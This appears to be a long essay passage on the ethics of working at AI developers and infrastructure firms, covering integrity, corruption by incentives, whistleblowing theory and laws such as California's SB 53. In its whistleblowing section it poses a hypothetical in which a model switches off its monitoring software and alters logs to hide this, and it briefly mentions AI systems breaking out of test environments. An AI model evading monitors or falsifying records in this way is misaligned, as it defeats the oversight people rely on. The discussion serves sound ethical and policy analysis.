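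Safety staff also improve their employer's reputation. Ellen, who calls this safety-washing, says a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Philosophers like Carlsmith face a similar charge of "ethics-washing", according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*. In El Destape's *Los filósofos escriben el “alma” de la IA*, the Chilean philosopher Camilo Pino says he thinks AI companies hire most of their philosophers for that purpose.

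Carlsmith publicly calls his employer a possible cause of human extinction. Letting staff write such things makes the company look unusually honest, and people may trust it more as a result.

A commenter on Ellen's post replied that if a worried researcher turned the job down, someone less worried would take it, and the company would look almost as good but have one fewer person arguing for caution. The commenter would even recommend jobs that advance capabilities, because colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's fears more easily than an engineer's. Ellen answers that people should consider what they could do as a group. If organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community might see that it needs to restrict the work. He would rather have less talented people fill the posts. 80,000 Hours told him it disagrees and that working at these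 companies can be the best step for some of its readers, even in jobs outside safety.

Managers can also move a researcher to other work. Ellen had heard third-hand, but couldn't confirm, that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours preparing its Gemini model for release. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. It advises staff to watch for such changes, to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to be ready to quit. A worker who can follow this advice has a reason to leave if her work changes, but little reason to refuse a useful job now. The risk of reassignment is a much more serious objection if she has a large mortgage and most of her wealth in her employer's shares.

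### Risk-reducing jobs at infrastructure companies

These arguments are mostly about frontier developers. 80,000 Hours says in a note that many of the same considerations apply to AI hardware companies such as Nvidia, and it counts improving hardware as work that speeds up AI.

Hardware workers also lack one defence that researchers have for staying. If researchers slow down while companies keep buying chips, somebody may later use all that compute at once, and AI may then advance too fast for anyone to adapt. 80,000 Hours calls this a hardware overhang and gives it as a reason why delay might backfire. A chip designer or an electrician can't appeal to this argument, because her work adds to the compute that piles up. Ellen doubts that the argument excuses even researchers, since chip makers expand largely because AI companies order more chips.

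Infrastructure companies control some things that matter for safety, including who can rent compute, where chips go and how secure data centres are. There is little public evidence about how much working on these things lowers the risk of extinction, so the case for staying in any particular job rests mainly on reasoning.

The case for staying is probably strongest for security work. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without its owner's safeguards. When a developer keeps its weights on rented machines, the cloud company's engineers help to guard them. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems does good regardless of how responsible the company is. Although good security might make a reckless developer more confident, theft would give its model to someone who may be even more reckless. Engineers can also make it harder for a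 model to break out. Marks notes that AI systems from several developers have recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies.

Cloud companies could also screen their customers. An engineer can see, without reading a customer's data, that the customer has thousands of processors working on a single job for weeks, which suggests a large training run. She could help her employer check who is behind such runs and turn some of those customers away. Export compliance staff similarly check that chip buyers are who they claim to be and that the chips stay where the law allows. These checks reduce extinction risk only if limiting some developers' access to chips makes the AI race safer, which people who fear an arms race between countries may doubt.

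A chip designer might work on hardware that lets governments check how people use it. In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. To enforce such a slowdown, governments would need to know who is training large models. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* describes hardware that can distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model, as a critical part of the solution. One clue is that thousands of chips training a model must constantly exchange results, while chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups. A designer could build tamper-resistant circuits that record these exchanges. Even if no government ever requires the circuits, designing them would take time she might otherwise spend making chips faster.

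Replaceability reduces the good these workers do as well as the harm. Customers pay for security, so a cloud company would fill a security job anyway. A chip designer who got her company to build a chip that reports on its users to a government could make a much larger difference, but few customers want such a chip, so the company has little commercial reason to let her try.

The researcher can move into risk-reducing work more easily than the other three example workers. She can ask to join a safety team, or apply to government institutes and nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, which look for people with her skills. This makes it harder for her to justify staying in her current role. The cluster engineer already knows the systems that need protecting, so she could retrain for security or customer screening, perhaps without changing employer. But if she spends one day a week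 on security and four keeping a training run going, she is still mainly speeding up AI development.

The chip designer could move to verification work if her company or a research group does any. She could also advise on export rules, which restrict chips based on their performance, though her employer might prefer that she design chips that fall just below the limit.

The electrician has the fewest opportunities to reduce the danger from inside. She could install the locks, cameras and alarms that protect a server hall, but any competent electrician would do this equally well. If governments ever agree to limit training runs, they will need inspectors who can estimate how much computing a building does from its power supply, and she could learn to do that. Until such jobs exist, she can hardly use Carlsmith's argument to justify wiring data centres for frontier developers.

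## Integrity, character and the gap between belief and work

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job would go to a man without scruples who would push the research faster.

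Bernard Williams invented George for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and weapons development would be slower. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer.

On the utilitarian view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. If George refuses, he is responsible for whatever his keener rival goes on to invent. Williams objects that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. People also build their lives around commitments, for example to a cause, a person or a career. A utilitarian must treat George's opposition to chemical weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and expect him to set it aside whenever other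 people's plans mean that doing so would produce more good overall. The rival's enthusiasm would then determine what George does with his life. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and deepest convictions.

Williams rejects the possible utilitarian reply that George should refuse the job after all because he would feel so guilty in the laboratory. If taking the job is right, the guilt is a mistake, and a utilitarian can't consistently give it much weight. Besides, George's revulsion expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and he doesn't regard it as an unpleasant sensation, like a headache.

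### George and the cluster engineer

The cluster engineer resembles George in that her employer would carry on without her, and her replacement might worry less than she does. But George has a better case for taking his job than she has for keeping hers. He can hardly find other work, while a bank or a hospital would probably hire her. His rival would speed up the research, whereas a less anxious engineer would keep the same processors running at about the same rate, so she can't claim to be slowing the work.

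She also already has the job, so leaving would change her life, while George can refuse his offer and go on as before. If she has spent ten years learning to run large clusters, her career may be one of her commitments too, and she will lose something important whichever way she decides. On Williams's view, she shouldn't decide by weighing consequences alone, but he doesn't say which commitment should come first.

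Unlike George, the engineer expects to die with everyone else if AI causes human extinction. She wants her children to live, and it would not comfort her that someone else had been running the cluster. Williams himself asks how far an objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed, whoever does it. People who fear extinction mostly object to everyone dying, whoever causes it. If preventing that is the engineer's deepest commitment, she would not betray it by taking a job that makes extinction less likely, even one she finds distasteful.

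### Inconsistency, hypocrisy and loss of integrity

Critics who ask why people keep building something they think could kill everyone may be accusing them of inconsistency, hypocrisy or a lack of integrity. A worker can have one of these faults without the others.

A worker is inconsistent if she does something she thinks she ought not to do. She can fear AI and work on it without being inconsistent, just as a nurse can think her hospital is dangerously run and go on working there. Her fear conflicts with her work only if she also thinks that her job makes extinction more likely and that she has no good enough reason to do it.

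A worker is a hypocrite only if she professes a standard she doesn't keep. For example, an engineer is a hypocrite if she tells her friends that no decent person would help a frontier developer and doesn't mention that her largest customer is one. If she has never told anyone what she thinks, she isn't a hypocrite, though she may be a coward.

A worker loses her integrity if she acts against her deepest commitments, usually because of a reward or a threat. Suppose she cares more about her children's survival than about anything else and thinks her work endangers them. If she stays only because she likes the salary, she is acting against her deepest commitment. If she needs the salary to pay for a child's medical treatment, she is acting on one of her deepest commitments, although she may still be wronging everyone else.

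If Hubinger honestly believes that his research lowers the risk, he has none of these faults. If he is wrong, his mistake is only factual, unless he deliberately avoided finding out the truth. Coxon isn't a hypocrite for keeping his OpenAI shares, because he publicly agreed that they were blood money, but he could more fairly be accused of inconsistency.

Someone who has never cared about anything except money can't lose her integrity by working for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* quotes the philosopher Lynne McFall: "In order to sell one's soul, one must have something to sell." Nobody would count this in her favour. Webber (2023) points out a related problem with Williams's account, which is that people can act on their deepest motives even when those motives are bad. A researcher who wholeheartedly wants superintelligence, whatever the danger, has integrity in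 Williams's sense, though it would be better if he had less of it.

### Wanting clean hands

Critics often say that people who resign on principle only want to keep their hands clean while others suffer the consequences. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams agrees that some people deserve this criticism. He distinguishes a person who acts out of generosity from one who acts to protect his image of himself as generous. A man may do something reckless because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan.

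By this test, the engineer is self-indulgent if she resigns mainly to think of herself as someone who resigned. But she can also be self-indulgent if she stays and gives $50,000 a year to malaria charities, because she may care more about her reputation as a hard-headed benefactor than about the children she saves. Williams thinks a large sacrifice is some evidence against self-indulgence, though not proof. Coxon's forfeiture of Anthropic shares is evidence of this kind.

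Williams also denies that integrity is a motive. People who have it think about the things they care about, which don't usually include their own integrity. So an engineer would probably do better to ask what she can't accept about the training run, and whether her leaving or staying would do anything about it, than to ask what would preserve her integrity.

He then uses the argument against the utilitarians. They want there to be generous and resolute people, but such people won't always do what the calculation requires, because their characters shape how they think. This point applies to AI. We are probably safer if engineers recoil from work they believe might kill everyone than if each relies on her own estimate of the consequences, since people can easily skew an estimate to justify keeping a good salary. The drawback is that some of these engineers will leave jobs in which they would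 have done more good.

### When a commitment requires staying

Elizabeth Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues that integrity demands far more of people than Williams supposed. She holds that any conception of integrity worth having commits people to extremely demanding obligations in the present state of the world, even on Williams's own view of what morality requires. Her conception is what the Stanford entry calls objective integrity, which requires a sure grasp of one's real moral obligations as well as loyalty to one's projects.

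Suppose a safety researcher has built her life around protecting people and really does protect more of them at a frontier developer than she could elsewhere. On Ashford's view, she might betray her integrity by leaving, however much she dislikes the company. The same reasoning would require her to leave if her work made people less safe. Ashford accepts that such obligations conflict with personal projects and thinks the conflict is unavoidable at present, though a better-ordered world could remove it. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, a reply from virtue ethics, denies that our duty to rescue a particular person in immediate danger shows that our general duties to humanity are so demanding.

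If integrity required correct moral views, though, we could no longer credit it to people whose views we think are wrong, which is one of the word's main uses. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who thinks the Pope is badly wrong about women in the Church but still calls him a man of integrity. Coxon and Hubinger can each think the other is wrong but has integrity, and it would be strange to say that one of them must lack it because they can't both be right.

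MacAskill uses an argument like Ashford's to defend harmful but well-paid jobs. He is willing to grant that George should refuse, but thinks most people who consider such jobs aren't like George. Many are young and haven't formed a deep commitment that the job would violate. Others have commitments that rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for a petrochemical company because its staff usually harm the environment. If she could do more for the climate by working there and donating her pay, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to give up that hatred. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, loathed the job, and used his earnings to support Karl Marx.

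Engels is a good example of someone who put up with a job he despised for the sake of what he believed in. But almost everyone who thinks AI may kill her family is committed to not helping it do so, so MacAskill can only argue that this commitment is mistaken. It is mistaken only if she wants the risk to be as low as possible and staying in order to donate would lower it, and nobody can yet show that it would. If she is instead committed to never gambling with other people's lives, donating would not show that commitment to be mistaken, because she would still be gambling with those lives.

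### Standing by one's judgement in front of others

Williams treats integrity as a matter between a person and herself, while Cheshire Calhoun, in a paper that Weithman (1995) reviewed, treats it as a social virtue. On her view, people are trying to work out together what is worth doing, and each owes the others her best judgement. In a passage quoted in the Stanford entry, Calhoun lists lying about one's views, concealing them, recanting under pressure and "selling them out for rewards" as failures of integrity, absent some special explanation.

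A researcher who resigns because she fears extinction, but tells everyone that she wants more time with her family, satisfies Williams and fails Calhoun's test. One who stays, and tells her managers and the public that she thinks the company is taking an intolerable risk, may pass it. Calhoun also expects people to respect other people's judgement, so she thinks fanatics lack integrity however firmly they stand by their views. A campaigner who won't listen to any researcher's reasons for staying falls short in this way.

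Weithman asks who belongs to the community of people reasoning together. Galileo and Luther acted as though their judgements mattered to everyone, and they turned out to be right, but most people who did the same would be deceiving themselves about their importance. For an electrician, the relevant community is probably her crew, her union local and her family. She can tell them what she thinks without assuming that it matters to everyone. Weithman also doubts that standing by a false judgement is a virtue, so on his view a worker should put some effort into checking whether she is right about the danger.

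### Courage, honesty and practical wisdom

Virtue ethicists who follow Aristotle place courage between cowardice and rashness. They understand practical wisdom as the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act accordingly.

For the electrician, honesty mainly means admitting to herself whom the building is for. She might need courage to raise her fears at a union meeting where most members are glad of the overtime. Practical wisdom should keep her from exaggerating her role. She would be rash and a little vain to resign and use up her children's savings because she sees herself as humanity's last defence, if her resignation delays nothing.

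The cluster engineer is more likely to deceive herself, since she is also paid well to stay. She could test her reasons by imagining that a bank has offered her the same pay. If she would accept at once, the good she says she does at the cloud company isn't what keeps her there. Asking for a transfer would take only modest courage, because the worst likely result is an awkward conversation.

A chip designer can truthfully say that weather forecasters and drug researchers will use her processor, but this is misleading if AI developers will buy most of the chips. Her objections have the most influence before her team settles the design, years before she can see how anyone uses it. A designer with practical wisdom would therefore speak early, even though she is least certain then.

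The researcher risks the most by speaking openly and also has the most information to share. If Coxon is right that staff at frontier developers voice more fear in private than to the press, many of them are not being fully honest, whether or not they ought to leave. But a researcher also needs to recognize the limits of her expertise, since three years of training models don't qualify her to predict how governments would respond to a slowdown.

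Two brave and honest researchers can disagree about whether to resign, so these virtues don't always settle the question. The Stanford entry reports Robert Audi and Patrick Murphy's complaint that integrity is a blunt instrument for judging particular acts, and the other virtues are only somewhat more precise. But a worker who is afraid, comfortable and silent, and who avoids thinking about the situation, fails by these standards. The virtues also direct attention to what years in the job will do to the person who stays, which counting expected deaths tends to leave out.

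### Whether AI companies corrupt the people who join them

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the job will corrupt the worried worker. In her view, people who join a frontier developer to change it are deluding themselves. One worried newcomer among a thousand colleagues, in a company that owes duties to its investors and is racing its rivals, will absorb the company's outlook long before changing it. Elmore thinks this strategy made some sense when the companies were small, but not after ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was. She regards OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams as proof that such teams are expendable.

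Elmore argues that the greater harm is silence. Staff may have signed nondisclosure agreements. People outside keep quiet too, because they hope for a job at one of these companies or don't want to offend friends who work there. She expects that almost nothing would change inside the companies if their worried staff left, but she wants them to leave because she thinks they would speak more clearly outside.

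Some of the evidence counts against her. Coxon came out more alarmed than most outsiders, Hubinger still speaks openly about extinction, and many employees signed the July letter. People who have worked at a developer also understand the systems better, and the public may take their warnings more seriously. But those who gradually stop worrying don't write resignation letters, so we can't tell from the public cases how common they are. A researcher might also keep believing in the danger while growing surer that her own company is the one reducing it. That belief would be more convenient than ceasing to worry, and much harder for an outsider to recognise as corruption.

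Two of the experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted anonymously share part of Elmore's worry. One says that people at companies advancing AI tend to have or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guesses that much of this comes from conformity and motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by where one would like it to lead. The other wouldn't be surprised if someone joined to learn skills, made friends among AI researchers and ended up dismissing the risk without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced her at the start. Both are giving impressions, and people who already think alignment is easy are also more likely to take these jobs, which would produce the same pattern even if no one changed their mind after joining.

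Experiments on other subjects give some support to the idea that interests distort judgement. In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of students to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a road accident, and offered them a bonus for guessing what a judge had awarded. Everyone read the same testimony. When students knew before reading which side they were on, those playing the injured party guessed about $18,500 higher than their opponents, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The same research group later found a similar bias among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards, though that isn't an independent replication.

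The evidence about pay is less simple. In Leon Festinger's 1959 experiment, students did a dull task and then told the next participant that it was enjoyable, for either $1 or $20. On a scale from −5 to 5, the twenty students who got $1 later rated the task at 1.35 on average, and the twenty who got $20 rated it at −0.05. Festinger argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, while people who lie for $1 have to persuade themselves that they meant it. If so, a very well-paid researcher might find it easier than a modestly paid one to admit that she is there for the money.

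That explanation now looks doubtful. In 2024 a team working in 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment with 4,898 participants, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The writers' opinions moved towards the essay's position, compared with those of people who wrote about something neutral. But they moved about as much when the writers had little choice as when they had chosen freely, whereas Festinger's theory predicts a larger change when people choose freely. Saying something repeatedly may change people's minds for reasons that have little to do with pay.

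Research on gradual commitment has a similar history. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found that 17% of Californian householders would let a stranger put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front garden. The figure was 76% among people who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny one. Later reviews of many such experiments found a much smaller effect on average. The effect may still influence someone who accepts a junior post for a year to learn, then a promotion, then a grant of shares that takes four years to vest, but the experiments don't show how much.

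All these studies involve small stakes and short periods, while an AI researcher may work among the same colleagues for years and own shares worth millions. She faces more pressure, but she also knows far more about her subject than a student knows about a lawsuit. To test the effect directly, researchers could survey new staff before they start and again later, and do the same with similar people who turned the job down. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect some drift in beliefs, but not to assume, as Elmore does, that it overcomes nearly everyone.

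Babcock's result gives a worker another reason to set her threshold for resigning before she joins, while she has no stake in the answer. Anyone who already has the job could ask a friend with no shares to hold her to it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard would find this plan incomplete. The Stanford entry recounts her discussion of Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give away his fortune one day and makes his wife promise to see that it happens even if he later objects. Korsgaard thinks he treats his future self as a stranger, when he ought to choose principles he can trust himself to keep. She may be right about what ideal integrity requires, but a worker who expects to be less reliable in five years has good reason to ask someone else to hold her to her decision, as the nobleman did.

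One of the experts also recommends spending some years inside AI companies and some outside. The cluster engineer needs this advice more than the electrician does. An electrician moves to another site when the building is finished, and few of her friends will own shares in an AI company. A cluster engineer might serve the same developer for years without meeting anyone who thinks its work should stop.

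The researcher may worry less after two years because she has learned something about how models behave, rather than because the job has corrupted her judgment. Campaigners who spend all their time with other campaigners also face pressure to conform. She can test her change of mind by asking whether she has seen a particular argument or result that would have persuaded her before she took the job. If she can't name one, she should distrust her new confidence, particularly if her shares are about to vest.

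## Whistleblowing: when it is permitted, when it is required, and who is protected

A worker who stays in her job can still speak out. Tyler Shultz discovered in 2015 that Theranos, the blood-testing company he worked for, was deceiving regulators and investors about its products, and he told a state regulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* uses his case to illustrate what most definitions of whistleblowing share: an insider discloses non-public information about something illegal or immoral, outside the usual chain of command, intending to solve the problem.

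Many business ethicists think whistleblowing needs a justification, because employees owe their employer some loyalty. They disagree about what justifies it, and about when a worker has a duty to do it rather than merely a right.

### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George developed the best-known test while writing about the engineers of the Ford Pinto, a car that could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original version. Workers may go public about the safety of a product if:

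1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got nowhere, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
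5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The first three conditions give the company a chance to correct its own mistake or the worker's. The last two mean she doesn't have to make a large sacrifice that would probably achieve nothing. Shultz and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars dealing with Theranos's lawyers.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, part of a course for engineers, gives a looser version. The worker has to use only as many internal channels as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety, and going public only has to be likely to prevent the harm without unreasonable drawbacks.

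Even the looser version fits extinction badly. Suppose a disclosure had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a rule that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would be 82,000. But the disclosure would probably fail, so De George would not call it a duty. A consequentialist would say that his threshold is wrong. De George's defenders can reply that a worker could invent numbers like these to justify almost any leak, and that requiring good evidence of success guards against this.

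### Davis's rival theory

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory doesn't fit the people we call whistleblowers. The theory excuses workers from heavy sacrifices, but whistleblowers usually make them. It also assumes that whistleblowers still have a good chance of preventing harm, but they often speak too late or without success.

His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Boisjoly opposed the launch and later testified to a presidential commission, too late to save the seven astronauts who died. De George's defenders can say that his testimony might have saved later crews, but he hardly needed strong evidence that it would for testifying to be right.

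Davis thinks the duty to blow the whistle usually derives "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*). On his theory, a worker must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing serious wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. She doesn't need strong evidence that speaking will succeed.

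The theory covers only people who are still insiders. The Stanford entry notes that many find this odd, because it means Edward Snowden, who exposed American surveillance programmes, wasn't a whistleblower. It would also exclude a researcher who resigns before speaking out, even if the company is still using a model she helped train.

### An incident the company hides

Suppose a researcher finds that a model doing routine programming for her company switched off the software that monitors it, then altered the logs to hide this. Her managers record the episode as a software fault and do not report it to any regulator.

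The incident hurt nobody, but she sees it as a sign that a later model could escape control, so the harm it threatens is as serious as any. Under De George's conditions, she should tell her manager, then the safety team, then the board. If she has reason to think someone would delete the logs, the looser version lets her skip some of these steps. The logs would convince an impartial observer that the incident happened and that the company concealed it. They wouldn't prove that AI is likely to kill everyone, but she can show that the concealment was wrong without proving that. A regulator who learns of the incident could demand better monitoring, so her report has a fair chance of preventing a repetition, whatever its effect on the total risk. She is therefore permitted to report the incident, and probably has a duty to.

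Davis would reach the same conclusion in fewer steps. The researcher's work makes the model more capable, her company is deceiving the people who are supposed to oversee it, and if she says nothing, she contributes to the deception.

The two theories give different answers when someone other than the researcher finds the evidence. A cluster engineer at a cloud company might notice the episode in her own network records. De George would treat her much like the researcher, because she knows the same thing. Davis's theory applies to her less clearly, because the wrongdoing is her customer's, not her employer's. An electrician who picked up a printout of the logs in a server hall would have no duty to blow the whistle under Davis's theory.

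It seems strange that the duty should depend so much on who finds the logs, when the danger is the same for everybody. Davis could answer that the electrician has an ordinary duty to raise an alarm, like a passer-by who smells gas, and that this duty is separate from whistleblowing. That is plausible, but he would then need to supplement his theory with something like De George's.

### A danger the company already admits

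Most workers who fear extinction from AI know only what people such as Evan Hubinger have already said in public, and are not aware of any hidden incident. A colleague of his who repeated those statements to a journalist would disclose nothing new, so by the usual definition she would be a dissenter and not a whistleblower.

Speaking is easier to justify when the information is already public, because the worker breaks no confidence and so doesn't need to satisfy De George's conditions or go to the board first. But it is harder to show that she must speak, because she can't prevent much harm by repeating what everyone can already read. Any duty to speak must come from honesty or from her duties as a citizen.

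On Davis's theory, if training the next model is wrong, a worker contributes to that wrong even if her employer openly admits the danger. With nothing to reveal, she has no reason to blow the whistle, but she still has a reason to leave, because she can end her part in the wrong only by changing her work.

Some insiders have non-public information without realising it. Coxon claims, for example, that staff voice more fear in private than to the press. If a researcher has heard her managers put the risk at 30% in meetings and at 5% before legislators, the difference is non-public information, and it may be evidence of deceit. She might also know that her company cut a safety test short to meet a launch date.

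Infrastructure workers usually know less about the models, but they may know other things worth reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer of the chip maker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. A chip designer who came across shipping records in a case like that would have something definite to report. So would a cluster engineer who knew that a customer was hiding a large training run from regulators, or an electrician who saw a supervisor sign off security doors that didn't lock. None of this would show that AI is likely to kill everyone. An electrician who knows only what she has read about extinction has nothing to blow the whistle on, though she can still refuse the work or speak at a union meeting.

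### Loyalty, secrets and dangerous information

The philosopher Ronald Duska denies that employees owe their company any loyalty, because he sees a job as just an exchange of labour for money. This view is close to the truth for an electrician who will move to another site after eight months, but less convincing for a researcher who joined a company because she believed in its mission. If that mission is to make AI safe, though, she can argue that warning people about a danger is the loyal thing to do.

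Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola go further and treat whistleblowing as part of an organisation's normal work. An organisation functions only if people perform their roles properly, so someone who reports a failure helps it correct itself. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that this account works only for organisations that are already fairly open. It suits a developer whose middle managers hid an incident from the board. But if the board itself approved the risk, the organisation would not see a failure to correct.

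Confidentiality is a stronger reason for silence than loyalty because the worker has usually promised it. But that promise does little to justify hiding a danger from the people it threatens, who never agreed to the secrecy. Most company secrets don't conceal a danger, though. If a researcher published her employer's training methods, rivals could catch up sooner, which would speed up the race she fears.

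Some information could also hurt people directly, such as an unrepaired security flaw or a technique that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. Government secrets raise a similar problem, and Delmas (2015) argues that leaking them is wrong on the face of it but sometimes justified. A worker can often reduce the harm by choosing whom she tells. The researcher in the example could give a regulator the complete logs but tell the public only that the monitoring failed and that the company hid the failure.

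Employers demote, bully and dismiss whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison. Eric Boot, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), asks whether anyone can have a duty to take such risks. Reporting in confidence to a regulator is usually less risky than going to the press, so a worker may have a duty to tell a regulator even if going to the press would be more than duty requires.

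### The agreement Kokotajlo would not sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI used money to get departing employees to promise never to criticise it. As 80,000 Hours explains, these non-disparagement agreements also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreements existed. The public therefore couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no worries or had signed an agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. It had vested, meaning he had already earned it, unlike the shares that Coxon later gave up. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. Kokotajlo later founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he estimates the chance of AI killing everyone at about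 80%.

By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo kept his freedom to disclose a dangerous model later. A worker who stays silent can change her mind next year, but one who has taken money for her silence must break a promise or pay the money back, perhaps just when she has learned something that people urgently need to know. The agreement itself did become public. It was non-public information about questionable conduct, and nobody who had signed could reveal it. Publicity ended the practice within weeks, and few disclosures meet De George's fifth condition so clearly.

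In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The risks they listed ran from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what the signatories feared was legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

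- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to take away vested pay as a punishment for it;
- to set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as well, provided that they protect trade secrets; and
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

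The fourth request resembles De George's third condition, since the signatories accepted that employees should publish secrets only as a last resort. The letter concerned companies that develop AI, but a cloud engineer or chip designer could ask her own employer for the same commitments. The independent body in the second request would then need to know about data centres or chips as well as models.

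### Whom the law protects

Most employees in the United States work at will, which means an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. No single federal law protects all whistleblowers. Most protections for private-sector employees cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, and it isn't generally illegal to build a model that might kill everyone. Securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which might help someone whose company hid a serious incident from investors. Anyone thinking of disclosing something should see a lawyer first.

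California has gone further for employees of frontier developers with *SB 53*, in force since January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* distinguishes two levels of protection. The Act protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53 itself. It protects warnings about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they come from "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It isn't clear exactly who belongs to this group, and the Act applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

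Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Extinction would easily pass the numerical threshold, but a worker would still need reasonable cause to think the risk was foreseeable and material.

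A critical safety incident is more specific. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition for setting a high bar, since a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. But the statute, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The hidden incident in the example might well qualify. Developers must report such incidents to the state, so concealing one would break the law, and the law would protect any employee who reported the concealment, whatever her job. Her colleague who only thinks the whole enterprise is too dangerous would be protected only if she were a covered employee.

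According to the text on Counsel Stack, a covered employee can take her information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with power to investigate, a list that does not include the press. A developer may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could no longer stop her from going to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to directors.

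SB 53 gives infrastructure workers little protection. A data-centre technician at a cloud company usually doesn't work for a frontier developer, and an independent contractor isn't an employee. Google's chip designers do work for a frontier developer, since Google trains frontier models, but assessing catastrophic risks is rarely their job. Technicians and designers employed in California can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older provision that protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law. SB 53 leaves that section intact, according to the text on FindLaw.

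New York's labour law gives workers broader protection. It covers those who tell a supervisor or a public body about an employer's activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. A technician or chip designer there could use it, but she would have to show that her own employer's activity was dangerous, and a general fear of AI may not be specific enough.

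In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, former staff, and people who work for subcontractors and suppliers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A contractor in an Irish data centre who had reasonable grounds to think a developer was hiding such an incident would be protected if she reported it. She could also go public if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger was imminent. A fear of extinction alone would not give her a breach to report.

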